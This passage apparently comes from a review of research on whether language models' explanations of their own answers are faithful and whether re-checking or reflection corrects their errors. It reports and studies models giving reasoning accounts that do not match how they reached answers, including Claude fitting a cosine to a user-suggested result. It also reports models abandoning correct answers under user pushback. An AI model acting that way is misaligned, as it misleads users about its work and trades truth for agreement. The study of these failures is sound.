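The sum is correct, so the false account does no harm here. But if the rough estimate had been ten too high, the model would have answered 105. An account based on carrying would then either arrive at 95 and contradict the answer, or include a mistake in the tens column to reach 105. A user who found that mistake would be correcting a step the model never took.

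Anthropic also traced a case in which Claude worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate, and then multiply it by five. The user suggested that the result was 4, and Claude wrote down 0.8 as the cosine because 0.8 × 5 = 4. When the researchers varied the suggested result, the cosine Claude gave changed to match. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, which Claude could work out, it got the root right whatever the user suggested.

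The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so Anthropic may have missed parts of the process. Users also can't simply replace a model's explanations with readings of its internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI observer three tools for reading that activity and asked it to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The observer predicted no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the conversation. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never detected that the feature had caused the behaviour.

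### Whether a stated reason does any work

The evidence so far concerns causes that explanations leave out. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons models do give. Open-weight models answered questions by choosing among several candidates with short profiles. They then had to name a candidate they had ruled out and state what its profile lacked.

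In one item, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010 and asked the model the original question afresh. (The sentence was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the profile lacked such a fact.) The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its first choice.

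Three models answered about 380 such items with four candidates each. In 25 items, the model switched to the rejected candidate after Rastogi supplied the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7. The ratio of 25 to 7 is 3.57, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26, but the difference remained significant after Rastogi corrected for 12 comparisons. In the other nearly 350 items, the fact and the irrelevant sentence led to the same outcome.

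If a date of death really matters to a model's choice, adding one to other candidates should also make the model more likely to choose them. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to test this, using a candidate the model had never mentioned. The counts were in the predicted direction, 17 to 6, but the difference was not significant after the correction. In a version with six candidates, it remained significant, but only because of one of the three models.

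The strongest result did not involve the stated reasons. In the six-candidate version, the same irrelevant sentence was much more likely to change the choice when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the unmentioned candidate's (36 items to 9). Almost any edit to the runner-up's profile may make the model's choice less stable. The irrelevant sentences also read less naturally than the relevant ones, which could account for some of the difference in their effects. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

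Checking the models' complaints against the profile is simpler and may be more useful to a reader looking for errors, since it requires no knowledge of the models' inner workings. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing. The rejected candidate was the correct answer in 18.8% of the items that Rastogi attempted. The experiment left these items out, so it can't show whether the models' reasons influence the decision when they reject the right answer.

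### Explanations after the truth comes out

Once a model has been told its answer was wrong, it has to explain the error but not find it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models were asked to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style, and most of the models attributed the answer to an adult. At the end of each session, the researcher told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led to its choices.

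The models almost never blamed the text or the setup. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than the other models, in 68 of its 114 explanations, and began 108 of them by thanking the user. When the models saw the texts without any background information, DeepSeek V4 matched only 23% correctly, where guessing would give 33%, and stated an average confidence of 88%. GPT-4o did about as badly, with 25% correct and 86% confidence, but mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of its 114 explanations. The two models therefore explained their answers very differently despite having similar accuracy and confidence.

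DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may well have been right, but the model could have produced it without any record of how it reached its first answer. Once the true ages are in the conversation, anyone can see that a teenager's formal essay fooled a reader who expected teenagers to write informally. A model can write that explanation from the visible facts, just as it can write reasons for a choice that an experimenter has swapped.

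The study is small, with three texts on one topic. It counted word patterns, which can't separate "I relied on a stereotype" from other uses of "stereotype". The models also explained their correct matches, so not every explanation concerns an error. The accuracy and confidence figures come from separate sessions, and a model carries nothing over between sessions. No model got a second attempt after the reveal, so a good diagnosis had no chance to improve the answers.

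### Explanations that predict behaviour but miss errors

If explanations were pure invention, they would not have helped observers predict models' behaviour, as they did in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. There, five observer models predicted how each of 18 models would answer questions similar to one it had already answered, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers measured the gain from explanations as a share of the possible improvement:

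gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 80% to 87%, for example, the gain is 0.07/0.20, or 35% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar test in which both people and models made the predictions, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites its results as positive too.

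Most of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the benefit fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. By that measure, the other models' explanations were about 90% as useful. The small remaining advantage suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but the evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about one of them, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

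Explanations can also make a model's answers easier to predict on average without helping an observer predict any of its errors. Suppose a model judges 100 patients. In 90 cases it relies on cholesterol and is right, and in the other 10 it is swayed by the order of the symptoms and is wrong. Its explanations always cite cholesterol. An observer who could predict 70 of the answers unaided might predict 90 after reading the explanations. That would eliminate 20 of the observer's 30 misses, or 67%, but the remaining 10 would be the answers the model got wrong.

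The gains varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The researchers warn that such an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

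Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar prediction test on unusual behaviour and mistakes, mostly in response to real users' prompts. The two Qwen models' explanations did not help any of the five observers, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose odd behaviour whose cause they could isolate, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary answers, but it does cover the cases where a user would most want an explanation to help.

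The type of task probably accounts for much of the difference. A patient's profile lists a handful of features, and a sensible explanation will mention some that matter. Odd behaviour often has causes that nobody would offer as a reason. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and wrote in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

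## What happens when a model re-checks its answer with no new information

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to check it without giving a reason for the doubt. Researchers usually study this by having the model answer a question, review its answer and write down any problems it finds, then answer again with the review added to the text. Apart from the instructions, all the new text comes from the model, so any improvement is called intrinsic self-correction.

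A re-check gives the model more computation but no new information. A model that answered 76 to the pencil problem gets another chance to multiply 5 by 16. GPT-4 could reject its own false factorization when researchers asked about it in a new session. But the re-check follows text that already contains the wrong answer and the reasoning for it. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself wouldn't give the right answer the first time.

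### The break-even point

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the correction rate and d the damage rate. After a re-check, the right answers are the ones that were right and survived, a(1 − d), plus the ones that were wrong and got corrected, (1 − a)r:

final accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − ad. This is positive only if

r/d > a/(1 − a)

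The right-hand side is the odds that the first answer was right. A model that is right half the time gains from re-checking if the share of wrong answers it corrects, r, is larger than the share of right answers it spoils, d. At 80% accuracy, r has to be more than four times d, and at 95.5% more than 21 times d, because the model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula and measures both rates in 11 models by asking each question a second time. The table shows results for four of the models on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems.

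| Model | Accuracy before | Correction rate (r) | Damage rate (d) | r/d | r/d needed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | about 75 | 22.3 | 95.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same ratio between the share of wrong answers they corrected and the share of right answers they made wrong. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose 2.7 points while GPT-4 Turbo's fell 1.5, because GPT-4 Turbo started with so few errors to correct. Qwen2.5 72B corrected only about one error in 13, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it almost never changed a right answer.

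Repeating the re-check doesn't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rate of correcting wrong answers (r) and the rate of spoiling right ones (d) stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards r/(r + d), wherever it started. This is also the break-even accuracy, above which re-checking does harm. For GPT-4 Turbo it is about 88%, so further rounds would lower the model's accuracy from 93.6% towards 88%. For Llama 3 8B it is about 84%, so that model has some room to improve.

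A model that can tell which of its answers are wrong also has to replace them with right ones. If a question has only one right answer, changing a right answer always lowers accuracy, but changing a wrong one raises it only if the new answer is right. Suppose half of the wrong answers that a model changes become right. At 95.5% accuracy, the model would have to change wrong answers at more than 42 times the rate it changes right ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

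### GPT-4 gets worse at school maths

In 2023, several research groups reported large gains from asking models to correct themselves. Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the multiple-choice test CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For GPT-3.5, they used the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, and for the other models they used a random sample of 200 questions from each.

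| Model and test | First answer | After one re-check | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 answers right at first, 183 after one round of re-checking and 178 after two. It had nine errors to fix, but the first round left it with eight fewer right answers, so it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5's score fell much further on CommonSenseQA, probably because the test's wrong options often look somewhat relevant. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems nudges it towards one of those options.

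They also tried less leading instructions, including "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", which is close to what an ordinary user might ask. With this instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. On CommonSenseQA it fell from 84.0% to 81.5%, then rose to 83.5% after a second round. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 58.0% and then to 41.5% on GSM8K. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for an explanation therefore did little harm, but it didn't bring out enough errors to raise accuracy.

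The earlier gains came mostly from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. In two of the earlier studies, the system compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. The model could therefore never change a right answer, so any correction raised accuracy. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the rule, it fell to 38.1%.

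Guessing would have done nearly as well. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if a program tried two of the other four at random whenever its first answer was wrong, it would find the right one half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. Most of the improvement can therefore come from knowing when to stop, and a user without the answer key doesn't know that.

Another proposal was to have several copies of a model debate. Huang and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5 through two rounds of debate on the full GSM8K test, for nine responses per question, and got 83.0% right. Voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers, got 88.2% with nine responses. With six responses, voting got 85.3% and debate got 83.2%. Debate did improve on a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but by less than voting did with the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues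 argue that debate is a way of picking the answer that several attempts agree on, so its gains are not evidence that the models found their mistakes by criticising each other.

Some gains also came from a poor first prompt. One earlier study asked a model to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but didn't clearly tell it to include all of them until the review stage. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, compared with 67.0% after correction in the original study. Adding the review step then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

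In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues sorted the published experiments by these flaws. They call a set-up unrealistic if it uses information a real user wouldn't have, such as the correct answer. They call a comparison unfair if the first answer wasn't the best the model could have given with the same instructions and tools. They also say that anyone claiming self-correction is the best available method needs to compare it with strong alternatives such as voting. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone made models correct themselves in general tasks, although it worked in a few unusually favourable ones.

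According to the survey, the review step is what limits self-correction. Recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it when an answer is easy to test, but checking a chain of arithmetic or a legal argument may take the same skills as producing it. Much of the early optimism about self-correction rested on the idea that recognising an error is the easier task.

### The case for neutral prompts

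Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that Huang and colleagues had tested the ability under bad conditions. They blamed prompts that suggest a mistake and a sampling temperature above zero. (The temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the system always takes the most probable one.)

In one example, a model was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when given a neutral instruction to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer.

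GPT-4 Turbo averaged 89.1% on six tests before any re-check. A "find problems" prompt cut this to 80.5%. A prompt that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect cut it to 86.7%, even though that wording looks balanced to a human reader. Only a neutral prompt, which used no such words, raised accuracy, to 89.7%. The neutral prompt also raised the scores of the three other models in the main comparison, by 0.9 to 1.1 points.

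The argument about temperature is simple. Suppose a model leans 80% towards the verdict that its answer is right. At temperature 1 it will still declare the answer wrong in one run out of five. In general, a leaning of α turns into a probability of

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

at temperature T, so 80% becomes 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches certainty as the temperature nears zero. This removes random changes of mind. It does nothing for a model that leans the wrong way, which will now defend its error every time.

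In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a higher temperature hurt GPT-3.5's re-checks but hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's. They attribute the difference to the order of each model's review, since GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons and GPT-4 Turbo gave its reasons first. Temperature can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero and both still got worse after re-checking.

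The gains that Liu and colleagues found are real but small, given that a single re-check takes three calls to the model. On GSM8K, the neutral version of the re-check raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, voting over three answers raised a slightly older GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

A separate test of Qwen 2.5 models found larger gains. The 14-billion-parameter model's average score on three tests of maths and logic rose from 73.7% to 85.4% after re-checking. But the 3-billion-parameter model started higher, at 80.6%. It would be odd for the larger model to be worse at grade-school maths, so the first prompt or the answer format may have lowered its first score. If so, the re-check was compared against an artificially weak starting point, which Kamoi and colleagues call unfair.

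### Later results with better methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison that tested a range of methods on several models, had results more favourable to self-correction. The table gives average accuracy for the methods that use no outside tools and for two baselines with no re-check. GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

| Method | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | GPQA |
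|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 86.5% | 80.0% | 18.6% |
| Chain of thought, no re-check | 92.0% | 78.0% | 16.5% |
| RCI (critique, then improve) | 87.0% | 76.3% | 20.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion without its tools | 67.6% | 63.9% | 19.3% |

On GSM8K, the two best methods gained more than five points over a plain answer, but so did writing out the reasoning before answering once. The gains on GPQA are far larger and need a different explanation. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the plain answers scored only 18.6%. At that accuracy, a re-check breaks even if r, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is just 0.23 times d, the share of right answers it spoils, so almost any second attempt would help.

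Tie and colleagues also measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its draft and answers them. Over three difficult tests, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong responses and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, re-checking lowers accuracy if it starts above about 84%. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K would have fallen from 95.5% to about 90% after one re-check, slightly below the 91.5% that Huang and colleagues measured.

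By this formula, the gain from re-checking depends heavily on the starting accuracy. If Claude's rates on each test applied to its own first answers, its accuracy on GPQA would rise from 32.3% to 51.1%. On AQUA, a maths test, it would rise only from 81.3% to 81.5%, and on HotpotQA from 88.3% to 88.5%, even though the correction rate was higher on those two tests than on GPQA. These estimates may be optimistic, because the responses Claude reviewed came from several models, and a model may judge its own errors differently.

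The models that Tie and colleagues class as reasoning models gained little from an added re-check, possibly because they already do some checking before they answer.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Under the formula, a re-check has to perform better as models improve, and the errors that remain may also become harder to correct. Li (2026) calls this the accuracy–correction paradox in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Li had three models attempt 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then asked each one to check its wrong solutions and correct any errors.

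DeepSeek-Chat had the highest accuracy, 94.0%, and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 was right 66.4% of the time and corrected 45 of 168 errors (26.8%). Claude 3 Haiku was right 70.4% of the time and corrected 43 of 148 (29.1%).

Li's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. About 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation slips, which another attempt can easily fix. About three quarters of DeepSeek-Chat's came from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it, and a model that has misread a problem is likely to misread it again. This is partly a selection effect, because a strong model solves the easy problems and the ones it still gets wrong would be hard for a weaker model too.

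The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both other models' rates. Each model also classified its own mistakes, so a model that misunderstood a problem could also have mislabelled its error. Yang and colleagues' figures for GSM8K only partly support the paradox. GPT-4 Turbo corrected a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 corrected 48.1%, slightly more than the 8-billion version.

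A model can have less room to spoil right answers even if its correction rate is no lower. DeepSeek-Chat corrected five answers, so spoiling five of its 470 right answers, or about 1%, would cancel the gain. GPT-3.5 could spoil 45 of its 332, or nearly 14%, and still break even.

Li also asked the models whether each wrong solution was correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10.1%, yet Claude corrected slightly more of them. Presumably Claude often solved the problem again and got a different result without identifying a mistake, much as other models silently replaced 96 with 80 in the pencil problem. GPT-3.5's high figure may not reflect good judgment, because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

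The same limitation applies to Li's most striking result. When the models could verify and re-solve each problem up to three times, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude corrected 60.8%. The test included only wrong answers, so it could not measure how often the procedure would change right answers to wrong ones.

### "Are you sure?"

Users often prompt a re-check by expressing doubt. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks and responded to each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model's final answers were less accurate than its first ones.

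A challenge like this contains no information about the subject, but in ordinary life it can still be evidence that the answer is wrong, because people are more likely to question wrong answers. Suppose a user challenges 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and the model is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the user will challenge 60 wrong ones and 180 right ones. Three quarters of the challenged answers are still right, so the model should re-check its answer but usually keep it. In experiments where every answer is challenged, a challenge is not evidence of an error.

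The wording of a challenge to the model's answer also matters. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes flat assertions such as "That is incorrect" from milder remarks such as "I don't think that's right", which question the answer without proposing another. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth.

A study of climate information, released by University College London and UNESCO in November 2026, shows that newer models still abandon correct answers under pressure from users. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered straightforward questions correctly about 90% of the time, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed the correct answers. All 15 models in this part of the study eventually accepted false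 claims. These included the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, according to Heath's (2026) *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*.

News reports differ on how quickly this happened. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, says that eight in ten of the models' concessions came at the first challenge, and IBTimes UK agrees. The second reading fits the other numbers. Accuracy dropped by 31 to 35 points, but it would have dropped by around 70 if the models had abandoned eight in ten correct answers at the first challenge.

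Some users in the climate study went beyond asking "Are you sure?" and presented plausible fabrications, so a model might have been responding to the invented evidence as well as the disagreement. The published figures also cover only correct answers, so they show a high damage rate under pressure but not how often the same pressure would have led the models to correct a real mistake.

Counting each reply as either yielding or resisting can also hide how clearly a model disagrees. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often answer users' false statements ambiguously, burying a correction among agreeable phrases. In tests with 300 people, the way a model worded and arranged its disagreement was related to how well it corrected their beliefs, so a model can be factually correct and still leave its user misinformed.

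### Revising more often without revising better

A developer could instruct a model to be more confident if it changes its answers too often, or more critical if it changes them too rarely. Yang and colleagues tried both instructions on Llama 3 8B. The table shows averages over three tests and the break-even accuracy calculated from them.

| Re-check prompt | Correction rate | Damage rate | r/d | Break-even accuracy |
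|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages confidence | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.8 | 79% |
| Asks the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Encourages criticism | 48.7% | 32.2% | 1.5 | 60% |

The critical prompt corrected more than three times as many errors as the confident one, but it also changed more than eight times as many right answers to wrong ones. Worked examples created a similar trade-off. The more examples Yang and colleagues included of a model keeping a right answer, the fewer right answers Llama changed and the fewer wrong ones it corrected.

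A better remedy would block only the harmful revisions, but Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why this is difficult. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the filter would have to judge whether that answer was right, and a model that could do this reliably would hardly need the filter.

In Hu's experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question and was then told how many other models had chosen a different answer, but not shown their arguments. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly explained that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse answer after being told that three other models had chosen it. A filter would need information about which way heat flows to block that switch.

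Hu measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The best signals from the models, such as stated confidence, token probabilities or internal activity, scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. Among Qwen2.5 models, scores stopped rising with size at about 7 billion parameters, and models of up to 72 billion did no better. A confidence filter could stop about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by stopping most of the useful ones too.

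Hu trained a classifier to separate harmful revisions from useful ones using the reasons the models gave for revising. Its AUROC was 0.46, no better than chance, and the reasons read much the same whether the revision had fixed a mistake or introduced one.

Hu then pushed the models' internal activity along a direction that distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, to make them trust their first answers more or less. This changed how often the models revised. But in models of up to 8 billion parameters, the rates of harmful and useful revisions rose and fell together, staying within five percentage points of each other over the practical range of push strengths. Stronger pushes reduced harmful revisions only by reducing useful ones as well.

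A model can revise its answers more often without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In an invented example, a model's doubt separates its wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of about 0.8. If it revises only when its doubt is strong, it changes 2% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it revises at moderate doubt, it changes 20% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones. Only the threshold for revising differs between the two cases. Suppose also that half of the wrong answers it changes become right.

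| Right answers out of 1,000 | Before | Revising at strong doubt | Revising at moderate doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 500 | 540 | 560 |
| Stronger model | 900 | 892 | 752 |

Revising freely improves the weaker model's accuracy, but even cautious revision lowers the stronger model's, so the stronger model would do best to keep its original answers. Re-checking doesn't help it at either threshold, but would if it could better identify which of its answers are wrong.

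Hu counts any move away from a wrong answer as useful, even if the new answer is also wrong, so the argument doesn't show whether the model can find the right one. The ceiling on discrimination was also measured on particular open models, and a model that could better detect its own mistakes would have a higher ceiling. But for any model, a filter that uses only the information the model already has can't be better than the model's own ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

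Combining several models doesn't remove the ceiling if they share the same misconceptions. Hu let groups of models revise their answers after seeing each other's. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, groups that started mostly right reached the correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, but groups that started mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 made no difference, and the majority usually overruled a minority that had the right answer. Voting beat debate on school maths, but it also fails when most of the attempts make the same mistake.

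## Whether reasoning models correct themselves before they answer

Reasoning models often re-check their work before they answer, without being asked. In the cases described so far, the model re-checked only after it had answered, because a user or an experimenter asked it to. Reasoning models' chains of thought are full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and a model may change its answer several times before the user sees one. *Drop the Act* (2026) mentions a school maths problem in which a model first answered 1,200, then subtracted a dragon's reach, which it had left out, and changed its answer to 200.

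This kind of reflection happens without a new message suggesting that something is wrong. Training also usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer, so the model isn't penalized for dropping an earlier one. But as in a requested re-check, the wrong answer is still in the text the model is continuing.

### Finding the first answer in a chain of thought

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open-weight reasoning models on five maths tests. Another language model marked every line in each chain of thought that gave an answer to the question (a "candidate answer"). Human checkers accepted about 94% of the marks in a sample of 100 solutions. A program then compared each candidate with the correct answer.

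The text between one candidate answer and the next counts as one reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. A model could also replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, or a right answer with a wrong one. If a chain of thought on the pencil problem gives 76, 76, 60 and 60, it contains three reflections, and only the second is corrective.

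More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory. Corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Magistral Small wrote an average of 9.3 candidate answers per solution on MATH-500, where it got 97% right, but about four on the harder AIME competition problems.

### Two percent of all reflections

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right, so it doesn't measure a model's chance of fixing a wrong answer.

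Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions with four reflections each, and 200 of the solutions start with a wrong answer. If 2% of the 4,000 reflections are corrective, and each of those 80 fixes a different solution, the model has corrected 40% of its wrong first answers.

Dividing the gain in accuracy from first to final answers by the share of first answers that were wrong gives a minimum for the share of wrong answers that reflection corrected. The true share may be higher, because right answers that the model changed to wrong ones cancel out some corrections. The table shows this minimum for four of the eight models, averaged over the five tests.

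| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers fixed (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

For all eight models, the minimum falls between 7% and 19%. It also varies greatly with the test, as DeepSeek-R1-0528 fixed a net 3% of its wrong first answers on AIME 2025 but 67% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 figure comes from only 24 wrong first answers, and some of those may have been marked wrong by mistake, since a misread line followed by the right answer looks like a correction.

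Another experiment supports the estimate for Qwen3-8B. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and stopped the reasoning there. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the reflections after the first answer had been removing about a fifth of the errors. Stopping early also reduced token use by 30%.

Reflection raised average accuracy for all eight models, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell when it was asked to re-check its answers. Most of the eight models started near 80%, so by the break-even formula they must rarely have changed right answers to wrong ones.

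When a model confirms its own answer, though, the reader gains little extra reason to trust it. Suppose Qwen3-8B never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Out of 1,000 first answers, 812 are right and stay right, and the model fixes 35 of the 188 wrong ones. Of the 965 answers it keeps after checking, 812 are right, or 84%, compared with 81% of all first answers.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about self-correction, using a different denominator. It compares the first solution in a chain of thought with the later ones and leaves out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a wrong first solution was followed by right ones in 5.4% of the remaining cases, and a right first solution was followed by wrong ones in 15.5%. Among wrong first solutions only, the correction rate was 6.4%. The damage rate, the share of right first solutions followed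 by wrong ones, can't be calculated without the excluded cases.

On the same test, Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.9% on its first answers to 70.8% on its final ones. Both results could be true if the model sometimes tries a wrong alternative and then returns to a correct first answer. Jiang and colleagues would count the alternative as harmful even though the final answer was right.

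### What models learn from examples of reflection

Even if reflection mostly confirms a model's first answer, training on chains of thought that include reflection can still improve the model. Kang and colleagues made six versions of a set of correct solutions, cutting them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary models on each version, using the same total number of tokens each time. With solutions written by Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection accounted for 0.3.

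The researchers suggest that long solutions show a model several ways to approach the same problem. Reflection contributed more when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, but still only 1.15 of the 3.8 points.

They also varied how many training examples contained a real correction, from none to all of them. The chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed by a right one stayed between 4% and 6% per reflection. If the attempts were independent, four reflections at 5% each would give a wrong answer about a 19% chance of being fixed.

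Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models tested before and after it. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1.

### Changes of approach

A model might also abandon its approach partway through and try another. DeepSeek-R1's developers drew attention to such "aha moments". To see whether these moments help, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label more than a million of their chains of thought. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way.

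The models changed approach in 6.31% of attempts. The smallest model was right in 2.6% of the attempts where it changed approach, compared with 16.4% of those where it didn't. Most of that gap comes from combining results across tasks, because more than 80% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed approach.

In maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% when a model changed its approach and 32.7% when it didn't. The gap shrank to about eight points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. A change of approach is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm, since a model may do it mainly when an attempt is already failing.

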